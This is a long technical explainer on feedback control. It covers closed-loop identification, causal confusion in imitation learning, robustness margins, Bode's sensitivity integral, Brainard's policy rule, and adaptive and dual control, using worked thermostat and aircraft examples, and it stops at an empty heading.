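| Gain 0.5, then 1.5 | 1.15 throughout | 300 | Between −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Random variation of 0.5 units | 1.29 | 400 | Any value |
| Random variation of 0.1 units | 1.16 | 10,000 | Any value |

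Raising the gain to 1.5 gives a quick answer without reducing comfort, although the heater has to work three times as hard. But if the second model were true, the experiment would make the room's temperature unstable. Adding variation is safer because it leaves the feedback unchanged. Making the variation smaller doesn't reduce the total extra squared error needed for a given precision. That total equals what the loop accumulates in 100 ordinary steps, whether the experiment is short and noticeable or long and unnoticed.

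### How much excitation is enough

Excitation is enough variation in the input to reveal what the input causes. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting of order m if no fixed weighted sum of m successive values, with weights not all zero, is always zero. A nonzero constant has only order one, because the difference between two successive values is always zero. A single sine wave has order two, and independent random variation has every order. Plants with more unknown parameters need signals of higher order.

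Gustavsson and colleagues proved that signals from outside the loop are enough to identify a linear plant if there is one independent signal for each input and each signal is persistently exciting of every order. This holds for any linear feedback, as long as the loop contains a delay. Without outside signals, switching between suitably different controllers also works, and two controllers are enough if the plant has as many inputs as measurements.

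A single unchanging controller can even be enough if it is complicated in comparison with the plant. Suppose the thermostat also uses the previous reading, so that u(t) = −0.4x(t) − 0.1x(t−1). The closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = (a − 0.4b) x(t) − 0.1b x(t−1) + d(t)

The coefficient of the older reading now gives b, and the other coefficient then gives a. This works only if the older reading has no effect of its own. In a real room it does, because the walls stay warm, and including this effect adds a third unknown to an equation with two coefficients. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that the engineer cannot tell from the records afterwards whether the assumed structure was right. The engineer has to know the structure from another source.

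Mišković, Karimi and colleagues warn in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems* that relying on the plant's natural disturbances may also require unreasonably long records. They say that varying one or more of the controller's targets is faster. If one target is the quality of a product, varying it means manufacturing goods of uneven quality, so an engineer can vary only the other targets. The paper's analysis shows that the estimates are then usually less accurate, and never more accurate, than if all the targets were varied.

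Gustavsson and colleagues found that keeping the feedback on can give a better experiment than switching it off. They compared experiments that produced equally large swings in the measured quantity. For a simple plant, the best experiment used feedback to suppress the disturbance as far as possible, then added random variation up to the allowed limit. Except in a special case, no experiment without feedback could match it, because the disturbance used up part of the allowance. When the limit was on the input instead, feedback had no such advantage. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, likewise concluded that closed-loop experiments lead to the best controllers if the model captures all of the plant's dynamics. Real models always leave something out, so this condition limits the result considerably.

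### Estimating the plant from closed-loop records

Even with enough excitation, methods that assume the input is independent of the disturbance give biased answers in a closed loop. The disturbance affects both the measurement and, through the controller, the input, so it is a confounder. Applied to the thermostat's records, a method that ignores the direction of time recovers x = −2u, which is the controller's rule, u = −x/2, solved for x.

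The direct approach fits a model to the inputs and measurements as if there were no feedback. It works if the method predicts each measurement from earlier data, the data are informative enough, and the model can describe both the plant and the pattern of the disturbances. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) demonstrates how much the last condition matters by giving students 10,000 measurements from a closed loop whose true plant they can look up. A model with the right number of plant parameters but no description of the noise differs greatly from the true plant. Adding a suitable noise model brings the estimate very close. Spectral analysis, which compares the input and the measurement frequency by frequency, shows a peak that does not exist in the plant, with narrow confidence intervals around it.

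The two-stage method does not need an exact noise model. The engineer first estimates how changes in the target affect the input, and uses this to reconstruct the part of the input that the target caused. The engineer then estimates the plant's response to that part alone. This removes the confounding if the reasons for changing the target were unrelated to the disturbance. The indirect approach also uses an outside signal, but the engineer models the entire closed loop and then solves for the plant, which requires knowing the controller. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) places the common approaches in a single framework and compares how their estimates behave with long records.

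All these methods depend on assumptions that may be slightly wrong. Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2008) want small errors in the assumptions to cause only small errors in the model, and argue that engineers must sometimes discard part of the data to achieve this. Discarding data can help because data from periods dominated by strong feedback can add more bias than information.

### Controllers that learn from another controller's records

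Sometimes the controller that produced the records used information that the records leave out. Suppose a caretaker runs the heater by hand, follows u = −0.5x, and also feels each draught coming and adds exactly enough heat to cancel it, so that u(t) = −0.5x(t) − d(t). The room then obeys x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). The input varies a great deal, but a model with a = 0.5 and b = 0, in which the heater has no effect, fits perfectly. The variation is useless for learning because it depends on the disturbance, and a program that has only the caretaker's log cannot detect that dependence.

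In imitation learning, a program learns to reproduce an expert's actions from records of what the expert observed and did, without trying to model the plant. De Haan and colleagues studied a failure of this method in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Many recorded variables vary with the expert's actions, but only some of them caused those actions. A program that bases its actions on the other variables can match the records well but fail as soon as it takes control.

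In the thermostat's undisturbed run, for example, the errors are −4, −2 and −1, and the inputs are 2, 1 and 0.5. An imitator could learn the correct rule, which sets the input to minus half the error, or it could learn to halve the previous input. Both rules reproduce the run exactly after the first step. But if an imitator using the second rule takes over when the error is −4 and the heater is off, its input stays at zero and the room stays cold.

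De Haan and colleagues found signs of this confusion in natural imitation tasks. Their remedy was to train policies for many possible causal graphs at once and then, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it, run targeted interventions to find the graph that matches the expert. They tested it only in simpler, artificial settings, where they had deliberately added a misleading variable. The number of graphs is also a difficulty, since n variables that might or might not matter give 2ⁿ possible graphs.

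*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses imitators that repeat the previous action, as in the thermostat example. Its method is simpler because the misleading variable is known in advance, and it can learn entirely from existing records. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the state in which each demonstration starts and uses the results to hide misleading variables from the imitator. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving an arm to a target, this worked almost as well as removing them by hand.

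Researchers were still working on this problem in 2025. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the bowl rather than the cup and still grasp the cup in every training example. *GABRIL* (2025) calls causal confusion a common problem in training neural networks, and uses records of where human demonstrators looked to steer the imitator towards relevant parts of the image. Gaze, varied starting states, interventions and prior knowledge of the misleading variable all supply information that ordinary demonstrations lack, as the theory of closed-loop identification would suggest.

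The same problem arises when people train a system on judgements instead of demonstrations. *Causal Machine Learning* reports a study in which programs learned a reward (a score for good behaviour) from people's comparisons of robot movements. In three tasks, the programs confused causes with correlates even after many comparisons.

Sequence models, including large language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence. A designer can use one as a controller by having it predict what an expert would do next and carrying out the prediction. Ortega and colleagues showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that this can create delusions, in which the model treats its own actions as evidence about the task.

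Suppose half of all houses have a heat pump with reversed wiring. Button A heats a normal house and button B heats a reversed one. Technicians who know the wiring press the right button 90 percent of the time, but the records don't include the wiring. The next temperature reading is higher 80 percent of the time after the right button and 20 percent after the wrong one. A sequence model now takes over a reversed house and happens to choose A, and the temperature falls.

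The fall in temperature is evidence of reversed wiring, and it alone should reduce the probability of a normal house from 50 to 20 percent. But in the records, technicians press A nine times as often in normal houses as in reversed ones. If the model treats its own press as a technician's, it calculates a probability of (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 69 percent. Each further press of A multiplies the odds of a normal house by nine, while each colder reading divides them by only four. After three presses and three colder readings, the model's probability is 92 percent, when it should be under 2 percent.

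To avoid this, the model has to treat each action as an intervention once taken, and learn only from what happens next. It needs information about which items in the sequence are its own actions and how they fit into the causal graph. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train such a model, using what actually happened for observations and what an expert would have done in the same situation for actions. The delusion depends on a hidden common cause, here the wiring, so the model can safely condition on its own actions if the records contain everything the technicians knew. Ortega and colleagues expect that many practical domains would not be significantly affected.

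### Checks before trusting a model fitted to operating data

Several inexpensive checks can expose a bad model before anyone acts on it.

1. Find out how the input was chosen. Ask the operators what they looked at, including anything that never reached the log, and when they overrode the automatic controller.

2. Try to predict the input from the logged measurements. If the prediction is perfect, as with u = −0.5x, the records determine the plant's numbers only with the help of assumptions about its structure. If it is imperfect, the remaining variation is useful only if it has nothing to do with the disturbances. A target that someone changed for a scheduled test probably qualifies. One that someone raised because of a frost warning does not.

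3. Compare the estimated plant with the controller's rule turned around. A close match suggests that the method has recovered the controller instead of the plant.

4. Check how often the sensors took readings. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, in which the current is exactly proportional to the voltage's rate of change. If the voltage varies at random and the readings are too far apart, the two records look like unrelated noise.

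5. List all the models that fit about equally well, and work out what each one recommends. If they all recommend roughly the same gain, the remaining uncertainty may not matter. If one of them recommends switching the controller off, it does.

6. Test the model under a different controller. Holding back part of the same records is not a sufficient test, because the model with a = 0 and b = −1 would predict the held-back part as well as the true one. Write down what the model predicts for a gain of 0.25, for example, and then try it. Before the trial, make sure that the loop would be stable under every model still on the list, and keep the old setting ready.

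7. For an imitator, measure its performance when its own actions determine what it sees next. Start it from states that the expert rarely visited, and repeat the test without access to its previous actions. A good match with the expert's recorded choices is weak evidence, since the imitator that halves its previous input would also achieve one.

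## Designing for a model that is wrong by a bounded amount

If these checks leave several models that lead to different controllers, the engineer can look for one controller that works acceptably with all of them. This requires knowing how much error a controller tolerates and what the engineer must give up to increase that tolerance.

### How wrong the thermostat's model can be

With a = 1, the bracket in the thermostat's closed loop is 1 − bk. Errors shrink only if this is between −1 and 1, so bk must be between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, the true b can be anything between 0 and 4. The designer expected b to be 1, so a heater three times as strong as expected would still bring the room to its target. A heater with a hundredth of the expected strength would too, but the error would take about 140 steps to halve.

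A delay that the model leaves out narrows this range. If heat arrives one step late and nothing disturbs the room, the error follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − bk x(t−1)

Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + bk = 0, whose two solutions have product bk. When bk exceeds 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers of equal size, √(bk), and the error oscillates. The oscillations shrink only if bk is below 1. At exactly 1, a room whose error starts at −4 cycles through −4, −4, 0, 4, 4, 0 forever.

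For a delay of n steps, the same method gives an upper limit of 2 sin(90°/(2n + 1)).

| Delay missing from the model | Stable if bk is between | With k = 0.5, stable if b is between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 2 | 0 and 4 |
| One step | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Two steps | 0 and 0.618 | 0 and 1.24 |
| Three steps | 0 and 0.445 | 0 and 0.89 |

The swings of the thermostat with the three-step delay in the first table of examples widened because its b was 1, just above its limit of 0.89.

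Every range in the table stops at zero, so the thermostat is unstable whenever the sign of b is wrong. If b is negative, 1 − bk is greater than 1 for any positive k. A negative k could stabilize a room with a reversed heat pump, but it would destabilize every normal room. No fixed k works for both kinds of room, but a controller that learns the sign of b as it runs can handle both.

Engineers express such tolerances as stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable, which is 4 for the thermostat without a delay. The phase margin is the timing error the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation's cycle. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the typical requirements for flight control as a gain margin of a factor of two in either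 direction and a phase margin of 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle.

Each of these margins measures tolerance of one kind of error alone. The thermostat tolerates a doubled b or a delay of two steps, but not both together, because bk is then 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.618. Grauer warns that a system with good gain and phase margins can still have arbitrarily poor tolerance of combined errors.

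### Guarantees for a whole set of plants

In robust control, the designer deals with combined errors by finding one controller that keeps the loop stable for every plant in a set of possible plants. The designer usually describes the set by a nominal model, which is the best guess, and a range of errors around it.

The rooms introduced earlier have b between 0.5 and 2 and a delay of up to two steps. The most demanding room has the strongest heater and the longest delay, so 2k must be below 0.618. A gain of 0.3 is safe for the whole set, but the original gain of 0.5 is not. The lower gain makes control worse in rooms where 0.5 was already safe. In a room with a weak heater (b = 0.5) and no delay, the error shrinks by only 15 percent per step instead of 25 percent. A draught that removes one degree per step leaves this room 6.7 degrees too cold instead of 4.

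A real plant can differ from its model in many ways besides strength and delay. Engineers account for them by describing how the plant responds to waves of different frequencies, since a linear system changes the size and timing of each wave separately. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, note that a nominal model is commonly quite accurate at low frequencies and less accurate at high ones. A model of a room might predict the daily temperature cycle to within a few percent but be useless for predicting changes that take a second.

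The designer can therefore state a maximum relative error W for each frequency and allow every plant of the form

true plant = G (1 + WΔ)

where G is the nominal plant and Δ is any stable system that makes no wave larger. Frazzoli (2011), in *Robust Stability*, shows how to write an uncertain strength in this form. If b lies between 0.5 and 2, the nominal value is the midpoint, 1.25, and W is the half-width divided by the midpoint, or 0.6.

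The small-gain condition tells the designer whether a controller K is stable with all these plants. A modelling error adds an unexpected signal, which travels round the loop and comes back to where it started. If it comes back smaller at every frequency, it dies out. If K stabilizes the nominal plant, the condition for stability with the whole set is

|W T| ≤ 1 at every frequency, where T = GK/(1 + GK)

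T is the nominal loop's response to a sinusoidal target at a given frequency. It is close to 1 where the loop follows the target well and close to 0 where it hardly responds. The condition therefore allows large modelling errors only at frequencies where the loop hardly responds.

The NASA workshop lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) proves that no weaker condition would guarantee stability for this set. If the product exceeds 1 at some frequency, some error in the set returns a wave of that frequency with the same size and timing, so the oscillation never dies out.

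The lecture compares two controllers for the same simple plant. The plant's model has an error of 10 percent at low frequencies and 100 percent at about 20 radians per second. The first controller reacts to changes up to about 6 radians per second. Its WT peaks at 0.3, so it would tolerate errors about three times as large as assumed. The second reacts up to about 30 radians per second, where the model is no longer reliable. Its phase margin of 76 degrees would easily pass the usual flight requirement, but its WT reaches 1.4, and NASA constructs an error well inside the assumed set that makes this loop oscillate forever.

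The small-gain condition can also reject a safe controller. In the thermostat's loop, with k = 0.5, the true stable range is b between 0 and 4. With a nominal b of 1, T is never larger than 1, so the condition guarantees stability only for relative errors below 100 percent, or b between 0 and 2. The condition depends on the size of the error and not its sign, so it can't cover errors above +100 percent without also covering −100 percent, which disconnects the heater. With a nominal b of 2, the condition guarantees stability over the full range from 0 to 4 for the same controller.

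LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes that the condition ignores any structure in the errors and can be very conservative, for example when two separate components are each uncertain. A designer who relies on it may accept a slower controller than necessary.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Some controllers have large margins even if the designer didn't specify them. A linear-quadratic regulator minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs over time. Its loop stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) describes these known guarantees and extends them to many nonlinear plants. The gain factor has no upper limit because these regulators act continuously,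 whereas the thermostat makes corrections only once per step.

These guarantees require exact measurements of the full state, meaning every quantity needed to predict the plant's future from its inputs. In a real room, the state includes the temperature of the walls as well as the air. A controller with only an air thermometer must estimate the rest. The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, which relies on a model of the plant. When the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, combining the filter with the regulator gives the best possible average performance.

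Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins this combination guarantees. The whole abstract reads "There are none." His proof is a small plant with two quantities, each of which grows by itself if nothing corrects it:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

The controller measures only x₁, with some noise. The random disturbance w has strength σ and acts on both quantities at once. The strength of the input is m, which the designer believes to be exactly 1. The controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is the weight the designer gives to errors relative to effort.

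The optimal gain of the regulator is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and that of the filter is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Doyle found that the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both f and d are always greater than 4, so an input 6.25 percent stronger than expected destabilizes every design. If q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, and an excess of 1 percent is enough. If q and σ are both 9,600, an excess of 0.01 percent is enough. An input that is slightly too weak can also destabilize the loop, because a second condition sets a lower limit on m that approaches 1 as q and σ grow.

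The fragility arises because the filter infers x₂ instead of measuring it, and does so partly from the input's predicted effect, calculated with m = 1. If m is really 1.01, every action adds an error to the estimate, and the regulator acts on that estimate. A regulator that measured x₂ directly would respond to the input's actual effect.

In Doyle's example, raising q or σ makes the design more sensitive to error, although he remarks that control engineers often raised them to make designs less sensitive. He adds that similar examples are easy to construct for plants that are stable on their own, and concludes that designers must check the margins of each design.

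His result rules out a general guarantee, but many controllers of this type are robust. He suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise, so that it relies less on its model. This works for his own plant if the designer assumes that the extra noise enters only where the input does. When this assumed noise is very strong, the loop again tolerates an input of half the expected strength.

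### Why reducing some errors amplifies others

Even with a perfect estimate of the state, a controller cannot reduce errors at every frequency in a real plant. When a disturbance makes the controlled quantity swing at some frequency, the sensitivity S is the size of the swing with feedback divided by its size without feedback, which equals the size of 1/(1 + GK). A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90 percent of the swing, and 2 means that it doubles the swing.

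The largest sensitivity at any frequency also measures how close the loop is to instability. Unlike the gain and phase margins, its inverse is a margin that covers combined errors in strength and timing. Grauer reports that aerospace recommendations for this margin typically range from 1/2 to 3/4, which allows a peak sensitivity of at most 2.

Bode's sensitivity integral sets a budget for the whole range of frequencies ω:

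∫ ln S dω = π × (sum of the plant's unstable growth rates)

The integral runs from zero to infinity. The equation holds for any stabilizing linear controller with one input and one measurement, provided the controller is stable and the loop's response fades fast enough at high frequencies. The term ln S is negative where feedback reduces a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one. For a stable plant, the right side is zero, so reduction and amplification must balance exactly. An unstable plant makes the right side positive, so amplification must outweigh reduction.

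Stein (2003), the published text of a 1989 lecture, compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Regulators with full-state measurement escape this rule in theory. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* shows that their sensitivity does not exceed 1 at any frequency. This is possible only because the response of their idealized loop fades too slowly with frequency for Bode's integral to apply. Real sensors and motors make the response fade faster, so the guarantee depends on leaving them out of the model.

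A designer can't spread the amplification so thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies that it does no harm. Stein points out that the loop would have to respond very precisely at those frequencies, and no physical system does. Beyond some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, unmodelled dynamics, slow motors and digital sampling make the response unpredictable. All the reduction and nearly all the amplification have to fit below that frequency.

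Consider a plant with an unstable pole at 1 radian per second, which means that an uncorrected error grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. Suppose that the available bandwidth is 5 radians per second, or roughly 0.8 cycles per second, and that the sensitivity is 1 beyond it. The peak is lowest if the sensitivity has the same value everywhere below 5, so that

5 ln S = π × 1, which gives S = e^0.628 ≈ 1.87

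Even this best case amplifies every disturbance below 5 radians per second by 87 percent. The feedback's only benefit is that it keeps the error from growing without limit. Suppressing slow disturbances as well requires a higher peak sensitivity. If the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to 1 radian per second and then stays level, its peak is 2.29, which exceeds the usual recommended limits.

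The minimum peak grows exponentially with the ratio of the growth rate to the bandwidth. For the same plant, a bandwidth of 10 radians per second reduces it to 1.37, and a bandwidth of 2 raises it to 4.8. Stein uses this to explain why people can balance a long stick on a hand but not a short one. A stick's growth rate is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length, so short sticks fall faster. A person's bandwidth stays at about 10 to 15 radians per second. With a bandwidth of 12 radians per second, the minimum peak is 2.1 for a four-foot stick and 4.4 for a one-foot stick.

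Stein applied the same calculation to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable in pitch. The instability's growth rate reached 6 radians per second, and he put the available bandwidth at 40. If the controller also had to perform well up to 3 radians per second, the peak sensitivity would be about 1.75. A loop built to match this calculation had a phase margin of 35 degrees, short of the required 45. Several teams had tried and failed to design a better controller with sophisticated software, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. From this case, Stein drew the rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

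Grauer, a NASA engineer, later repeated the analysis with detailed models of the X-29 and confirmed the figure of 40. Stein had attributed the limit mainly to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate, but Grauer found that it came from the actuators, which move the control surfaces, and their interaction with the control law. A part of the control law that compensates for lag had raised the usable bandwidth from about 25 to about 40.

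The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, although Stein treats it as fixed by the hardware. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, an estimate based on the hardware alone predicted better robustness than the detailed models did. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to replace direct calculation of the margins. The integral is exact, so the imprecision comes from estimating where the model stops being reliable.

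### Worst cases and averages

Robust control gives every plant in the set equal importance, however unlikely it is. An alternative is to assign probabilities to the plants and choose the action with the best average result. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, applied this approach to economic policy and found that uncertainty about an action's effects considerably changes which action is best. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, he assumed that policymakers did not know the values of some parameters in their model.

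Suppose the controller gets only one chance to correct an error x, and the effect b of one unit of input has mean μ and standard deviation s. The expected squared error after the correction is

(x + μu)² + s²u²

The second term is the price of acting on a plant with an uncertain response, and it grows with the square of the action. The total is smallest when

u = −μx/(μ² + s²)

With μ = 1 and s = 0.5, the factor is 1/1.25, so the controller should act at 0.8 of the strength it would use if b were known to be 1. Uncertainty about the disturbance does not change the best strength, because it adds the same amount to the expected squared error whatever the controller does.

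If b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it has this mean and standard deviation. The table compares Brainard's rule with worst-case design for a room that starts at −4.

| Rule | Input | Error if b = 0.5 | Error if b = 1.5 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average squared error (Brainard) | 3.2 | −2.4 | +0.8 | 3.2 |
| Smallest worst error | 4 | −2 | +2 | 4 |

Here the worst-case rule acts more strongly than Brainard's because it is designed mainly to protect against the weak heater. But worst-case design can also require weaker action. In the earlier set of rooms, protecting against the strongest heater with the longest delay meant lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.3.

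Brainard's rule became popular with central bankers. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, comparing it to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown potency. *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* (Jefferson, 2024) gives an example from the late 1990s. Alan Greenspan repeatedly persuaded his colleagues at the Federal Reserve to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates, and inflation fell while employment grew.

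Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, also describes situations that call for stronger action. Policymakers who can't assign probabilities to the possibilities and want to avoid the worst of them often have to respond more strongly than they would under certainty. When they are unsure how persistent inflation is, averaging and worst-case methods both tend to lead to a stronger response, intended to keep people from coming to expect high inflation. In autumn 2008, the Federal Reserve quickly cut its interest rate to almost zero.

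Brainard's formula is also unsafe if a controller applies it repeatedly without learning. Suppose b is +1 with 90 percent probability and −1 otherwise. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the rule gives a gain of 0.8. After one correction, the average squared error falls to 36 percent of its initial value. But in a plant with b = −1, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step. After two corrections, the average squared error is already higher than if the controller had done nothing, and it keeps growing.

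### When the true plant lies outside the assumed set

All these guarantees depend on the true plant belonging to the set, as MIT's course notes on robustness state. The set can exclude plants that seem very close to the model. In the form used above, G(1 + WΔ), the true plant may have fewer unstable modes than the model, but those it has must grow at exactly the modelled rates. An aircraft that diverges at a rate of 6.1 when its model has 6 is outside the set, and the designer needs another description of the error to include it.

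Outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds, but the loop may still be stable. The thermostat with k = 0.3 is safe for b between 0.5 and 2 and delays of up to two steps. If the delay is really three steps and b is 1, the loop is still stable. If b is 2, a room that starts 4 degrees too cold swings to 6.6 degrees too warm and then to 9.8 degrees too cold. In both cases, the room is still 4 degrees too cold at the first three readings after the start, so those readings cannot be used to tell which will happen.

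Designers often overlook limits on the input because linear models leave them out. Suppose an unstable plant follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the input can't exceed one unit in either direction. From an error of −4, the largest possible correction gives −3.8, and the controller can recover. From −6, it gives −6.2, and the error grows whatever the controller does. In a linear analysis, a gain of 1 would appear stable from any starting point.

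A limit on how fast an input can change has a similar effect. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with such a limit, the aircraft responded normally to small commands, but once the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, a slightly larger command made it diverge. In February 1989, a prototype of the JAS-39 Gripen, another unstable aircraft, crashed while landing. When Stein gave his lecture later that year, investigators had not published a final conclusion, but media reports blamed how the control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

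The Gripen had three digital control channels and three analogue backups. Stein explains that redundant channels protect against broken components, since the working channels can outvote a failed one, but an undiscovered design error can affect every channel in the same way. Some aircraft therefore use channels with different hardware, software and control laws. A designer can also allow for large, fast movements by assuming a lower available bandwidth, but under Bode's integral this worsens the trade-off between reducing and amplifying disturbances.

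Bounding b or the delay does not protect against some structural errors. A guarantee for the room's temperature does not cover the heater's fumes. Moving the thermometer to an unheated hall makes b effectively zero, which is outside even the widest range in the thermostat's table.

When a small-gain test fails, the proof constructs a specific error that destabilizes the loop. NASA's lecture suggests adding this error to a detailed nonlinear simulation. If the simulated plant includes limits on the input, the simulation can reveal failures that the linear analysis would miss.

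## Correcting the model while the controller runs

A fixed controller has to work for every plant the designer considers possible, and for some sets of plants no fixed controller does. Suppose an error doubles at every step unless something corrects it, and the designer doesn't know which way the input pushes. The plant then follows one of these equations:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − u(t)

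With the rule u = −kx, each step multiplies the error by 2 − k in one plant and by 2 + k in the other. The error shrinks in the first plant only if k is between 1 and 3, and in the second only if k is between −3 and −1, so no single k shrinks the error in both.

A controller can find out which plant it is controlling by acting once and observing the result. From an error of 1, an input of 1 leads to an error of 3 in the first plant and 1 in the second. The controller then knows the sign and can remove the whole error at the next step. If disturbances never exceed some known size, any input larger than that size still reveals the sign. A controller that changes its own rule in response to what it observes is called adaptive. Adaptation widens the range of plants that one controller can handle, but the range is still limited.

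A controller can also handle these two plants without learning from the results, by alternating between k = 2 and k = −2. In each plant, one of these gains removes the whole error. But the other gain then multiplies any new error by 4, so disturbances of up to one degree can keep causing errors of up to five degrees. Once a controller has learned the sign, the same disturbances cause errors of at most one degree. Alternation also works only if the designer knows the strength of the input to within about 12 percent.

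### Searching for an unknown sign

In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum, responding to a question from the control theorist Stephen Morse, found a smooth rule that works without knowing the sign. The plant is dx/dt = ax + bu, where a and b are unknown and b is not zero. The controller follows

u = N(k) x, with dk/dt = x² and N(k) = k² cos k

Here k is a running total of the squared error, so it can only rise. As it rises, N(k) makes increasingly large swings between positive and negative values. While an error persists, the controller therefore pushes harder and harder in both directions.

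To see why this works, multiply the plant's equation by x. The left side becomes the rate of change of x²/2, and the right side becomes (a + bN(k)) x², which equals (a + bN(k)) dk/dt. If k starts at zero, adding up both sides over time gives

x²/2 = x₀²/2 + ak + b ∫ N(s) ds

where x₀ is the initial error and the integral runs from 0 to k. The integral swings in both directions by amounts that grow like k², which eventually outweighs ak. If k rose forever, the right side would sooner or later become negative whatever the sign of b, but x²/2 can't be negative. So k stops rising, which means that the total squared error is finite and the error dies out.

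The search can temporarily make the error much larger. With a = 1 and an initial error of 1, the error peaks at 2.3 if b is 1 and at 7.1 if b is −1. A persistent disturbance is worse because it keeps the error from vanishing completely, so k keeps rising. The controller then moves away from a gain that works and eventually tries the wrong sign again, with a larger gain than before.

### Estimating, acting and updating

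Most adaptive controllers fit a model to the data instead of sweeping through possible gains. The controller starts with an estimate of the plant's unknown parameters and acts as if the estimate were certain, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. It then compares the result with its prediction and updates the estimate.

Suppose a room's temperature error follows x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t), where u is the radiator input and b is the warming per unit of input. A controller designed to halve the error at each step sets u = −0.5x/b′, where b′ is its estimate of b. It starts with b′ = 1, but the radiator has half the expected strength, so b = 0.5. When x = −4, the controller applies an input of 2, and its model predicts two degrees of warming. The room warms by only one degree, so the controller changes b′ to 0.5, which doubles its gain. The error then goes from −3 to −1.5 and continues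 to halve.

With random disturbances, one reading is poor evidence about b, so the controller should move its estimate only part of the way towards the value implied by the latest reading. Small moves average out the noise, but they make the estimate slow to adjust if the plant changes.

A structural error can make this cycle destructive. Suppose the heater works exactly as expected, but a draught that the model leaves out lowers the temperature by one degree at each step. The room has settled at −2, where an input of 1 balances the draught. The controller now starts adapting. At each step, it moves its estimate b′ one tenth of the way towards the latest change in temperature divided by the input. At first the temperature doesn't change, as if the heater had no effect, so the estimate falls and the gain rises.

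This improves control for a while, shrinking the error from 2 degrees to 0.5 after 16 steps. But by then the estimate has fallen to just under 0.25, which puts the gain just above 2, the loop's stability limit. The estimate keeps falling, and about ten steps later the temperature begins to jump back and forth by growing amounts.

Adding the draught to the model would not be enough to determine b. In the settled room, the input is 1 and the temperature is constant, so the readings fit any b as long as the draught removes exactly b degrees per step. Separating the two effects requires excitation, meaning enough variation in the input, but good control reduces that variation as it settles the room.

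### Actions that also inform

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum, who developed the theory of dual control around 1960, argued that a controller's action both moves the plant and produces information about it. An optimal controller balances these effects, so it may allow a larger error now to control the plant better later.

In the plants discussed earlier, the error doubles at each step without control, the input's effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, and disturbances are at most 0.1. The initial error is 1. Brainard's rule, which minimizes the expected squared error at the next step, sets the input to zero because the input's average effect is zero. The error grows to about 2, the controller learns nothing about the sign of the effect, and the rule sets the input to zero again. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, omitting the small contribution of the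 disturbances themselves.

| First input | Average squared error after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (Brainard's rule) | 4 | 16 |
| −2, as if b were certainly 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.2, as a test | 4.04 | 0 |

The test adds almost no error and is large enough to reveal the sign with certainty. The certainty-equivalent controller also learns the sign, but only as a side effect of control, and if its initial estimate is wrong, the error first grows to 4.

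Finding the best test is easy here only because the disturbance has a fixed limit. With unlimited noise, no single test settles the question, and the controller has to carry a belief about the plant from one step to the next. This belief becomes part of the state it controls. To choose an input optimally, the controller must consider every possible next reading, the belief each would justify, the best next input for each belief, and so on to the end of the task.

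The number of possible beliefs grows too quickly for this to be practical. If a plant has five unknown numbers and the belief about them is a bell-shaped distribution, describing that belief takes five averages and fifteen variances and covariances. If each of these 20 numbers can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible beliefs, and each needs its own best action. Designers therefore usually keep certainty equivalence and add a small test signal when the estimates become too uncertain.

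### The Rohrs counterexample

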